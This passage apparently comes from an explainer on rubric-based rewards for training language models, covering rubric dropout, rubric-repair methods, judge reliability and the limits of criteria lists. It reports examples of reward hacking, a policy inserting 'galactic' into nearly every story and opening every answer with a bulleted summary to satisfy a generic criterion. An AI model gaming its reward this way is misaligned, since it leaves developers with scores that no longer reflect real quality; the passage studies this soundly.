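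Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one still counts 75% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Other methods change the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's mistakes. Unlike dropout, which only ignores some of the existing criteria, both methods can address missing ones.

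Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* both used stronger models to measure quality. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so its verdicts on single criteria are fairly credible. The judgments of overall quality are less reliable, because a model that prefers short answers would also have favoured the untrained policy.

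### What can be put on a list

The best argument for rubrics is that people can inspect and correct them. When Baldo and colleagues' policy began putting the word "galactic" in almost every story, the reward model's scores didn't reveal the problem. If a rubric had rewarded the word, someone could have found the responsible criterion and deleted it. Specific criteria are also hard to satisfy by style alone. If a criterion requires a rent figure, a warm, confident tone doesn't meet it, but a preference reward model might well overlook the missing figure.

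This advantage depends on the criteria being specific. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. A generic criterion leaves good organisation open to the judge's interpretation, which a policy can exploit just as it can exploit a preference score.

The best argument against rubrics is that nobody can foresee everything that matters. Suppose the letter to the landlord meets all seven criteria but mentions that the tenant broke the heating. It gets full marks, even though the admission could leave the tenant paying for the repair. A person comparing it with another letter might notice the admission because they aren't restricted to a list of criteria. A reward model trained on such comparisons has some chance of learning that these admissions are bad, but the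 rubric can't penalise them until somebody adds a criterion.

For a letter, a developer can keep adding criteria as problems appear, and after a few rounds the list may be good enough. Poetry is harder. A rubric for a poem about winter could require a consistent metre, an original image and a change of mood before the last line, and a dull poem could have all of them. If the developer adds the criterion that the poem should be moving, the judge has to give the same kind of unexplained verdict that the rubric was supposed to replace.
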